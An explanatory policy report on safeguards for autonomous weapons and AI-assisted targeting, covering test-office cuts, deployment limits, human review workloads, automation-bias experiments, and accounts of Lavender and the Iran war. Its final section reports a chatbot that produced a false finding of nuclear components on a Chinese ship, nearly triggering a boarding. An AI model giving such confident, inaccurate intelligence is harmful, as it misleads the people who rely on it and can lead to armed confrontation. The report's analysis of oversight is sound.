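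### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The United States has fewer people overseeing weapons tests than it had in early 2025. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run most of the tests, but they also want the weapons, so DOT&E checks their plans and results and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense.

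On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to at most 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within a week, although it could ask for contractors again after 60 days (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). The official reasons were that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

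The office had 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives a breakdown by unit that adds up to only 89 posts in May 2025, and does not explain why. It also shows a partial recovery, from 30 posts in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed from oversight had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided it no longer needed to watch others.

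GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know. Losing the contractors cut off access to test data for about two months. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. This is worrying for autonomous weapons because jamming and false signals are among the first things an enemy will try on them.

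Fast-track programmes get even less scrutiny. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a pathway for fielding weapons quickly. Staff told GAO they feared the services might use this pathway to avoid some operational tests. That fear is unconfirmed, but a drone maker with a weak product would have an obvious reason to prefer the pathway.

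Hegseth had some grounds for reform. GAO's December report criticised the Pentagon's test policies for failing to involve testers early and test in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations and parts of five more. But in an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the Pentagon had acted on none of the recommendations and had offered no analysis to justify the staff cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Both are Democrats who oppose the cuts, though their letter relies heavily on GAO's audit. The promised saving is also small, about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget proposed for 2027.

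Capaccio reports for Bloomberg that lawmakers approving $839 billion in defence spending gave the office strong but non-binding support, saying that it helps prevent "catastrophic failure". Amy Henninger became its director in March 2026. She had told senators that she wanted "automation everywhere", but not at the expense of live testing, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025). Automation is well suited to scoring images and running simulations, but it is less likely to replace a specialist who can tell that a jamming trial was too easy.

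By the end of July, the office had also taken its annual reports off its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives the official reason, that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. In mid-August, the watchdog group POGO found the files still available at their old addresses and republished them, so the removal probably kept little from any foreign government. The worry is reasonable for future reports, since a public account of how to jam a drone would help an enemy do it. But the law requires an unclassified version, which can leave out such details and still show Congress, allies and rivals whether a weapon passed its tests.

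## Limiting where and how the weapons are used

Testing makes a weapon's mistakes rarer, but no affordable test programme can rule them out. An army can also reduce the harm a mistake does by choosing where and how to use the weapon. If a gun fires at a false target over empty sea, it wastes ammunition, but in a crowded harbour it could kill people or start a crisis. These precautions, called "safer deployment patterns", are limits on what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and rules for what it does when something goes wrong.

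Armies also have a legal reason to set limits. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), users must judge every possible strike in advance, which they can do only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, lists much the same limits, including one on how many attacks a weapon may make by itself. But the draft says only that states "should" adopt these measures, and it is not binding while the talks continue.

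### What each limit prevents and what it costs

Blanchard explains that armies value autonomous weapons for their reach, persistence and speed, and because they can work without a radio link. Most limits take away some of these advantages.

Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships, prevents them from attacking things that are only sometimes military. A farmer's lorry becomes a lawful target only if an army uses it, for example to carry shells, but the weapon's stored profile of a lorry is the same in both cases. The ICRC therefore considers it difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons lawfully against objects that are not military by nature. The limit would constrain attackers considerably, because armies depend on bridges, fuel depots and borrowed civilian vehicles, and a person would have to choose each of those targets.

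A geographic limit keeps the weapon away from places where a wrong match would matter most. Scharre (2023) notes that the Pentagon's directive has required one only since 2023, while the 2012 version limited only time. The 2023 revision also calls for measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave as intended, replacing the earlier word "ensure".

Targets can move out of a small search area before the weapons arrive. Just Security gives the example of drones sent against a tank formation that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and which has since scattered. At 30 km/h a tank can cover 10 km in that time, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Drones limited to searching within 3 km of the sighting would cover 9% of that circle. If the drones arrived after five minutes, the tanks could have gone no further than 2.5 km and would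 still be within the search area. An army that launches its drones from closer can therefore limit them to a much smaller area.

A time limit stops a weapon from acting on old information. Refugees may enter the area after launch, or the governments may agree a ceasefire. A commander can foresee such changes fairly well over ten minutes but hardly at all over ten hours. The drawback is that the weapon can't threaten a target for as long. If an enemy learns that a radar-hunting drone circles for only 20 minutes, it can keep its radar off until the drone's time runs out.

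A cap on the number of attacks limits the harm from repeated mistakes, since software that mistakes one bus for a launcher will probably mistake the next one too. The cap has to cover the whole group of weapons, because 50 single-use drones with the same fault could hit 50 buses without any drone exceeding a limit of one. Such a cap is reasonable for weapons that search for targets, but a ship facing a dozen missiles can't stop after shooting down three to ask permission to continue.

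The distance from civilians must allow for the blast, errors in navigation, and how far people could have travelled since anyone last checked. A car at 60 km/h covers 5 km in five minutes, so a longer flight needs a wider margin. This limit rules out attacks in most towns, and an enemy can exploit it by parking launchers beside houses, although the law of war forbids using civilians as shields.

Keeping autonomous weapons away from a rival's forces reduces the risk of escalation. A drone that stays far enough from a rival's ships cannot hit them by mistake, and their crews are less likely to take it for the start of an attack. But the owner gets less warning of what the rival is doing, and the rival may move into the empty space. Once the two countries are at war, this limit makes little sense except around nuclear forces and the networks that protect them.

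Recall lets a commander cancel an attack after launch, but it needs a radio link that an enemy can jam or imitate. Self-deactivation needs no link, and treaties have required it for some mines for over a century. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines said that drifting contact mines must become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines requires that at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The CCW experts' draft calls for timely deactivation, a built-in way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself, or both, but it sets no figures like these that testers could check. The main drawback of self-deactivation is the money lost when a drone that cannot get home destroys itself.

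Finally, someone has to decide what the weapon does when communications fail. It can fly home, wait for the link to return, finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, or keep looking for new targets to attack. Flying home is usually safest, but it lets an enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. This argument is good over open ocean, where a large ship that matches a stored warship profile is probably a warship, but poor over a coastal city. A commander could set the weapon to keep looking for targets for another 20 minutes over a mapped stretch of sea and to fly home from anywhere else.

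The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes its proposed limits as in line with current military practice, which would make them easy to accept. But they are becoming harder to accept. The ICRC now reports that armies are developing swarms and loitering munitions for attack, and expanding the types of target and the situations in which the weapons are used.

### Releasing a weapon in stages

A government can start by allowing only the uses in which a mistake would do the least harm, then allow others as evidence accumulates. The table sketches one way to do this.

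| Stage | What weapons may attack by themselves | Record needed to enter the stage | Events that force a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missile defence | Incoming missiles, shells and drones, to protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases | Range trials that include friendly and civilian aircraft | The weapon fires at a crewed aircraft or ship, or its crew cannot stop it in time |
| 2. Equipment away from civilians | Listed radars, warships or launchers, within a set area and time | Crews at stage 1 have shown that they can stop wrong attacks; the new weapon has flown over similar areas with firing disabled | The weapon attacks something off the list, leaves its area or fails to obey a recall |
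| 3. Wider use | Listed military equipment with civilians possibly nearby, under tighter limits on time and number | A long run of stage 2 operations without a wrong attack; flights with firing disabled in places where civilians live | An attack harms civilians whom the planners did not expect to be there, or doubtful matches become more common |

The stages do not allow attacks aimed at people. The ICRC would also stop at stage 2, because it wants these weapons used only where civilians are absent. A government could reasonably do the same and treat stage 3 as something it may never need.

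A good record at one stage is weak evidence about the next. A ship's gun that has shot down missiles for 40 years has never been tested on telling a launcher from a timber lorry. The main benefit carried over from missile defence is people's experience: crews know how to stop a weapon, and officers are used to investigating its mistakes. Each new weapon therefore needs flights with firing disabled, in which the software records what it would have attacked. The record should also count the harmless things the weapon met and left alone, because a year without mistakes is not evidence of safety if the weapon spent it in a hangar.

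An army can collect similar evidence from weapons it already uses with less autonomy than they are capable of. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether each attack goes ahead. If the army records every target the software proposes and whether the operator approves it, the refusals show which mistakes the drone would probably have made alone. Operators will also approve some bad targets, so a separate team should review a sample of the approvals.

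A step back should apply to every weapon with the same software, since they all share the fault. It should also be automatic, because otherwise the decision falls to officials who want the weapon, probably in the middle of a war. A software update that changes how the weapon recognises targets should also trigger a step back until testers have checked it. An enemy could exploit an automatic rule by faking an incident to ground a whole fleet. A short suspension, which ends if the logs show the weapon was not at fault, would limit the damage.

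Armies have not followed any such sequence so far. Israel sold the radar-seeking Harpy decades ago, and Russia appears to have gone straight to using weapons that seek out propane tanks in a city.

### A patrol drone near a disputed sea border

In an invented example, a country has a small naval outpost on an islet 40 km from a sea border that its neighbour disputes. An armed drone patrols the water in between. It flies at 150 km/h, its camera can identify a boat 20 km away, and it carries six missiles with a range of 8 km, meant to shoot down explosive drones before they reach the outpost.

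In calm times, the operator can notice and correct a wrong turn within four minutes, during which the drone covers 10 km. The drone's position estimate may be off by 2 km, and a missile can travel another 8 km. If the drone stays 20 km from the border, neither it nor its missiles should cross, and its camera can still reach the border. In a crisis, the neighbour may jam the link, and the operator may need ten minutes to regain control. The drone covers 25 km in that time, so the safe distance grows to 35 km, and the camera no longer covers the last 15 km before the border. An unarmed drone could patrol 8 km closer, reducing the unseen strip to 7 km.

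| Setting | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Targets it may attack by itself | None | Uncrewed aircraft flying towards the islet, within 5 km of it |
| Distance from the border | At least 20 km | At least 35 km |
| Duration | Patrols of up to 12 hours | Permission to fire lapses after 30 minutes unless an officer renews it |
| Number of attacks | One for each approval | Four, then an officer must renew the permission |
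| Civilians | Operator checks for fishing boats and aircraft before approving | As in calm, and no automatic fire while the supply helicopter is flying |
| Recall | Operator can recall it at any time | The same, and it lands if its permission lapses |
| Lost link | Lock the missiles, wait five minutes, then land | Lock the missiles and land at once |

In the crisis, only the settings that protect people on the islet become looser. An explosive drone at 180 km/h covers the last 5 km in 100 seconds, long enough for a person to approve one shot but probably not ten. All settings that would bring the weapon near the neighbour's forces become tighter. Many officers would want the opposite, since the usual response to a threat is to send patrols forward. The tighter settings do let the neighbour's boats come closer unseen.

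If the missiles lock when the link fails, the neighbour can disarm the drone with a jammer. The outpost therefore also needs a gun that its crew controls by cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

Calm settings also carry risks. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, although the two countries were not at war. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. A crew can switch to crisis settings only if somebody recognises the crisis in time, so the outpost should practise switching until it takes seconds.

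An officer, never the drone itself, should turn on the crisis settings. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons wants states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The crisis settings should also lapse after a few days, because people lose track of which mode a machine is in, as an officer apparently did before a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18.

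### What ship defences have taught navies

The ICRC has urged states to learn from weapons that already select and attack targets. Ship defences are the obvious ones to study, since navies have used them for over four decades. Navies do not appear to publish a full record of their mistakes, but several accidents involving Phalanx, one of these defences, are well known.

In an exercise off the American east coast in 1989, the gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some of the rounds struck USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby ship, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri but injured no one. In 1996, the Japanese destroyer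 Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely, and investigators blamed an officer for giving the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range.

Better recognition software might have prevented some of these accidents, but simple limits would have too. The El Paso's gun needed a rule against firing again at something already falling, and all three ships had friendly forces within reach of their guns. Two of the accidents happened in exercises, which were evidently unsafe but show that a navy can find such faults in peacetime.

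The long service of these guns is much weaker evidence that other autonomous weapons are safe. Few harmless things fly straight at a warship at missile speed, but a drone searching a road for launchers meets far more objects it could mistake for its target. Defense One (2021) noted that autonomous weapons existed only in "extremely limited circumstances", and gave Phalanx as an example.

### RAND's tactical wargame

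Wargames can show how commanders would use machines that do not exist yet. In a US Army wargame that Breaking Defense (2019) described, a captain named Belanger led a 40-person platoon with air and ground robots. The players needed two or three runs with the full set of robots before they could coordinate them in a single assault. Belanger said repetition allowed them to add more control measures and involve people more. He also doubted whether a new lieutenant, who would normally lead a platoon, had enough experience for the job. An army might therefore want to limit who may command such a force as well as where it may operate.

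RAND compared remote control with full autonomy more directly. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to pit an American company with robotic combat vehicles against a Russian one. According to *Bringing Robotic Warfare Into Combat Formations* (Wallace and Mills, 2021), the players attacked the same kind of position in two games, set in the Baltic states in the 2030s.

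In one game, people controlled the robots remotely. Each crewed control vehicle could run only two robots, needed a direct line of sight to them, and lost control if the enemy jammed the link. The Americans could not mass their robots against one position. An enemy could also disable the robots by destroying their control vehicle, as Keller (2021) pointed out in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics. In the other game, the robots could find, identify and attack targets without human help, which the Army did not then plan to allow. RAND found that, compared with both the autonomous and the crewed vehicles, the remotely controlled ones had distinct disadvantages that an enemy could easily exploit.

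The game is good evidence that a fragile radio link is a disadvantage in battle, but it is no evidence that autonomy is safe. RAND, as quoted by Wallace and Mills, wrote that the autonomous vehicles "never failed to do what the players wanted", so the game left out the mistaken attacks that operational limits are supposed to contain.

Players used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait. This makes sense in a battle, but near a disputed border it could draw fire and start one. Officers and engineers also discussed which weaknesses designers would have to fix, and what commanders would need to understand, before commanders would accept the vehicles. These discussions may have been the most useful part of the experiment. The players then changed how they used the vehicles.

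A writer for Forbes concluded from the game that the Army should choose either crewed or fully autonomous vehicles rather than a compromise between them. Wallace and Mills, who worked on the Army's robotic vehicles, disagree. They want soldiers to start with imperfect robots because good tactics take years of practice. American troops, for example, first used night-vision devices in Vietnam and needed decades to master fighting in the dark. Their argument against waiting for full autonomy is compatible with a pause on autonomous weapons. A pause could exempt the robots they want to field now, which cannot yet find targets by themselves.

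### What states can learn during a pause

Supporters of a pause expect governments to use the time to find safer ways to deploy these weapons. Armies can learn much of this from exercises, because many of the limits depend mainly on their own machines. Engineers can test on a closed range whether a drone stays inside its area, stops when its time runs out, responds to a recall and works properly under jamming. Commanders can also learn which limits make the drone useless.

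Armies can learn some of what exercises leave out by watching other countries' wars, including how heavy jamming gets and which tricks enemies try. Russia sent its Uran-9 robotic vehicle to Syria, where it performed poorly, and other armies could learn from this without sending a robot of their own. But outsiders get only part of the information. Just Security describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly choose and attack targets without contact with an operator. Outsiders can learn from its wrecks what equipment it carries, but not how many harmless vehicles it correctly ignored.

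An army can learn some things about a weapon only by using it in war. No exercise can fully reproduce an enemy who will die if the drone finds him, or show whether frightened soldiers will keep to a 3 km search area or redraw it to cover the whole front. It is also hard to simulate how a particular rival will react, although unarmed patrols in peacetime would give some idea. During a pause, an army is therefore likely to learn more about time limits, recall and lost links than about how well a weapon recognises targets when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

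Wallace and Mills warn that machines developed through small engineering trials do well in those trials but may not suit soldiers, who use vehicles differently from engineers. Their own example suggests that much of this problem can be solved without combat. At Fort Polk in Louisiana, ordinary soldiers operated supply lorries that autonomously followed a crewed lorry, and the developers used the soldiers' comments to work out new tactics.

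This exposes a problem in the sample pause, which keeps the weapons away from ordinary units by stopping fielding. An amendment could let one ordinary unit train with dummy warheads on a closed range. That unit would then be ready to use live warheads as soon as the pause ended or broke down, and a rival would have reason to ask to train a unit of its own.

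## Keeping people in control of attacks

Limits on area, time and targets reduce the harm a weapon's mistakes can do, but most people who worry about autonomous weapons also want somebody to be able to stop a mistaken attack. This is usually called "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. Roughly, it means that people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. Governments disagree about what that requires, and the United States prefers the wording of Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

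Neither phrase specifies whether the person would notice a mistake and could do anything about it. An officer who clicks "approve" 500 times a day and never refuses satisfies a rule requiring a human in the loop, but may not prevent any mistaken attacks.

### What an overseer needs

The most obvious requirement for human control is time. An overseer needs minutes to look for civilians, compare a drone's picture with a map and read the intelligence on a target. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute at most.

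Extra time is of little use to an overseer who sees only what the machine displays. If software draws a red box around a lorry and labels it a launcher, she can study the box for ten minutes and learn very little about whether the label is right. She needs information that did not come from the same software, such as a second sensor, last week's photograph of the same road, or a register of schools and hospitals. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a missile warning in 1983, could compare the warning with what he knew from elsewhere. His computer reported only five missiles, but he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds, and ground radars did not confirm the launch.

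Training has to cover how the system fails as well as how to operate it. Exercises should include incorrect recommendations, because crews who have only seen correct ones have had no practice at spotting errors.

The overseer also needs the authority to refuse. A lieutenant may hesitate to reject a target that a general's staff has ranked first, especially if approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation. An army can correct this by making approval and refusal take the same effort, and by letting a refusal stand until a named senior officer overrules it.

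Refusing must not damage the overseer's career either. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him afterwards, officially for failing to fill in his logbook. The pressure will usually be more routine. If a headquarters counts strikes but not correct refusals, a careful reviewer looks slow. An officer who refuses a strike on a real launcher may also take the blame for the rockets it fires the next day, while one who approves a strike on a bus can point out that the computer flagged it as a target.

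Human oversight can fail if the overseer lacks time, training or a second source of information, even if she has the other two. An overseer with good training and an hour to decide will still approve an attack on a bus if it looks enough like a launcher on her screen and she has no other source to check.

### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

An army can require a person to approve each attack, let a supervisor veto attacks that would otherwise go ahead, or rely on limits that a commander sets before launch.

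| | Approval of each attack | Supervision with a veto | Limits set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead if it is within the limits |
| Suits | Attacks that can wait, with a working radio link | Defence against missiles | Empty sea or open country, with or without a link |
| Breaks down when | Proposals outrun the reviewers, or the link fails | Several warnings come at once, or none comes for hours | Something changes after launch |
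| Early sign of failure | Checks get shorter and refusals disappear | Objections arrive after the shot | Commanders keep widening the limits |

Requiring an overseer to approve each attack gives her the most control, because nothing happens until she acts. If the link to the weapon fails, everyone notices. But if proposals come faster than she can check them, she may keep approving them anyway, and her records will look the same as a careful overseer's unless somebody measures how long each check took.

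A supervisor with a veto has to notice a problem and act before the weapon fires. Suppose she watches a group of drones that each give 20 seconds' warning of an attack, and she needs 15 seconds to judge whether to stop it. If the warnings arrive at random, one a minute on average, there is a 22% chance that another will come before she has finished with the first (1 − *e*^−0.25). When that happens, she will often have to let one of the attacks go ahead without judging it properly.

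Supervisors can also lose attention during long quiet periods. In wartime research for the Royal Air Force, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and found that they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Someone supervising a weapon that has worked correctly all day may likewise stop watching closely and miss an error.

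With control through limits, the commander makes the judgement before launch, when there is time to spend an hour on it with lawyers and maps at hand. This needs no radio link, but it fails when something happens that the commander did not foresee. The limits may also loosen over time, because commanders are tempted to widen them a little whenever the drones return without finding anything.

The most important difference between the designs is probably what the weapon does when the overseer does nothing. If hesitation is likely to get people killed, as when a missile is flying at a ship, the weapon can reasonably fire unless someone objects. If a wrong attack would be worse than a missed one, as with most attacks on vehicles near civilians or near a rival's forces, it should hold its fire until someone approves. The designs can also be combined. A commander can set the area and the time,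 and a reviewer can approve each attack while the link lasts.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a decision-support system proposes 100 targets an hour and a proper check of each takes one person ten minutes. (These numbers are invented.) The checks take 1,000 minutes of work every hour, so the army needs 17 reviewers working without breaks. Running the system day and night in eight-hour shifts takes 51 people.

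With only five reviewers, the army has 300 minutes of reviewing time for 100 targets, or three minutes per target. The queue makes the reviewers less careful even if nobody orders them to be.

How much this matters depends on how many errors reviewers miss when they have less time. Suppose five of every 100 proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches 90% of the wrong ones with ten minutes for each proposal, 50% with three minutes and 10% with 36 seconds.

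| Reviewers | Proposals an hour | Time for each | Wrong targets approved in a ten-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100 | 10 minutes | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 3 minutes | 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 36 seconds | 45 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 minutes | 1.5 |

In the last row, the army has slowed the system to match its reviewers. This is the simplest safeguard against hurried approval, and engineers could build it in by having the software withhold the next proposal until a reviewer is free. But the army gives up 70 proposals an hour, most of them real targets, and a commander under attack will want them.

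Adding a second approval does not help if the number of reviewers stays the same. Five people who must each review every target have 36 seconds for each one, and if they all read the same file, they will tend to miss the same things.

### Lavender, and the targeting of Iran

The journalist Yuval Abraham accused the Israeli army of a practice close to the one in the third row. In April 2024, he published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call into a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The officers said the army let them rely on Lavender's lists after a manual check of a sample found it was right about 90% of the time. One said that he spent about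 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human".

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 names, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking each name for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours, compared with about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. The time saved makes the shorter check attractive, but a reviewer who confirms only that someone is a man cannot tell whether he is a fighter, a civil defence worker or a man who shares a fighter's name.

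The army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, partly take the army's side. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they say the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders chose to accept. But the Post also reported that, when the war began, the army started requiring only one piece of human-gathered intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction.

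Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records. The 20-second figure comes from someone who did the work, though practice may have differed between units. Both explanations could be true, since commanders who accept more uncertainty will probably allow shorter checks. If commanders lowered the standard, more attentive reviewers would not have fixed the problem, because they would have been correctly applying a bad rule. In every account, Lavender was a decision-support system and people ordered the strikes.

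The United States has since used similar software on a large scale. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, its 18th Airborne Corps used a program called the Maven Smart System to find targets with 20 people. They compare its performance to that of a cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000. With one person spending ten minutes on each target, 20 people could check 120 targets an hour, but only if they did nothing else. Some of the people in the larger cell presumably used to notice mistakes.

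Air Force Times reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that software generated hundreds of the coordinates. That is about 42 targets an hour, so seven reviewers working at a time could have spent ten minutes on each. The Pentagon can easily provide that many reviewers, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets well before the war.

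More time for human review might not have prevented an American missile strike in late February that hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Critics at first suspected AI, but people familiar with the campaign blamed human error, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Central Command had reportedly used old intelligence that did not show the school. Investigators later found that an analyst's note had gone unread and that targeting systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A reviewer with the outdated file would probably have approved the strike even with ten minutes to decide, but might have refused it in 30 seconds with a current list of schools.

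### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is hard to measure in war, so researchers have turned to simple tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then played ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and ten or seven seconds for each round. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the source as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training. Recommendations were correct or incorrect at random.

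Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change varied with how much people knew about AI and how often they had used it. It rose from 20% for those with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. For an army, the worrying group would be soldiers who have had only a short introduction to an AI system.

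This is better evidence of when people rely on a machine than of when they rely on it too much, because a change of answer counts whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice only 18% of the time, against more than 25% for those who got none right. So teaching reviewers to recognise targets well without help may protect them from over-reliance as much as teaching them about AI. The 16% estimate is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

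#### The West Point study

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer themselves.

| | Matched public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
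| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that military training was the cause. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

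The cadets also considered how well tested their adviser was said to be. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser was thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when told it was unfinished, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. That is a sensible habit, but in this experiment the "thoroughly tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the "unfinished" ones, so officers who trust test reports need those reports to be honest.

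Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, a tendency called algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. The 702 members of the public played 3,510 easier rounds and received AI advice in roughly 45% of them, or about 1,580. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592 cases of aversion, so they seem to have wrongly included rounds in which people kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

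The cadets worked in much easier conditions than soldiers at war. Each saw ten aircraft, once, with no lives at stake and no queue of aircraft waiting. An 8% chance of following a wrong recommendation is therefore likely to be near the low end of what an army should expect from tired people on a night shift. The design also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

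Better software may also make reviewers worse. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 999 good proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next to be bad. So an army that cuts its software's error rate by a factor of ten should not assume that wrong attacks will fall by as much.

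People may defer to a chatbot more readily than to a label on an aircraft. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and sometimes rely on the model even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the answer nearly led to an armed boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on 18 September in a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, after speaking to four people familiar with it.

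The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not catch the error and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the claim look like ordinary intelligence.

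Commanders accepted the analyst's report and prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials reviewed the underlying intelligence. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

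The analyst failed to check the chatbot's answer against available intelligence about the manifest before writing the report. The commanders who trusted the report made a more understandable mistake. A finished report normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources, and nothing in this one suggested otherwise. The commanders could see its conclusion but not the evidence behind it.

Officials caught the error by going back to the original intelligence, which gave them information independent of the chatbot, and they had the authority to stop an operation already under way. But they caught it only just before the boarding. They may have looked twice because seizing a Chinese ship is unusual and obviously risky. People would not give the same attention to the 400th vehicle on a day's target list.

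No autonomous weapon was involved. A person asked the question, a person sent the report, commanders planned the operation and people would have carried it out. Neither a rule that a human must approve every use of force nor a pause on autonomous weapons would have changed anything.

A simple rule might have stopped it much earlier. Intelligence reports could mark every claim that came from an AI system and link it to its source document, and a second analyst could read that document before any forces move. There was very probably time for this, since a cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 28 km in an hour and would not have escaped during an hour's delay. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common standard for catching them.

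All four sources for the account are anonymous. US Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times noted in Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The type of chatbot affects the remedy, since an army can change its own system but may have to forbid an outside one.

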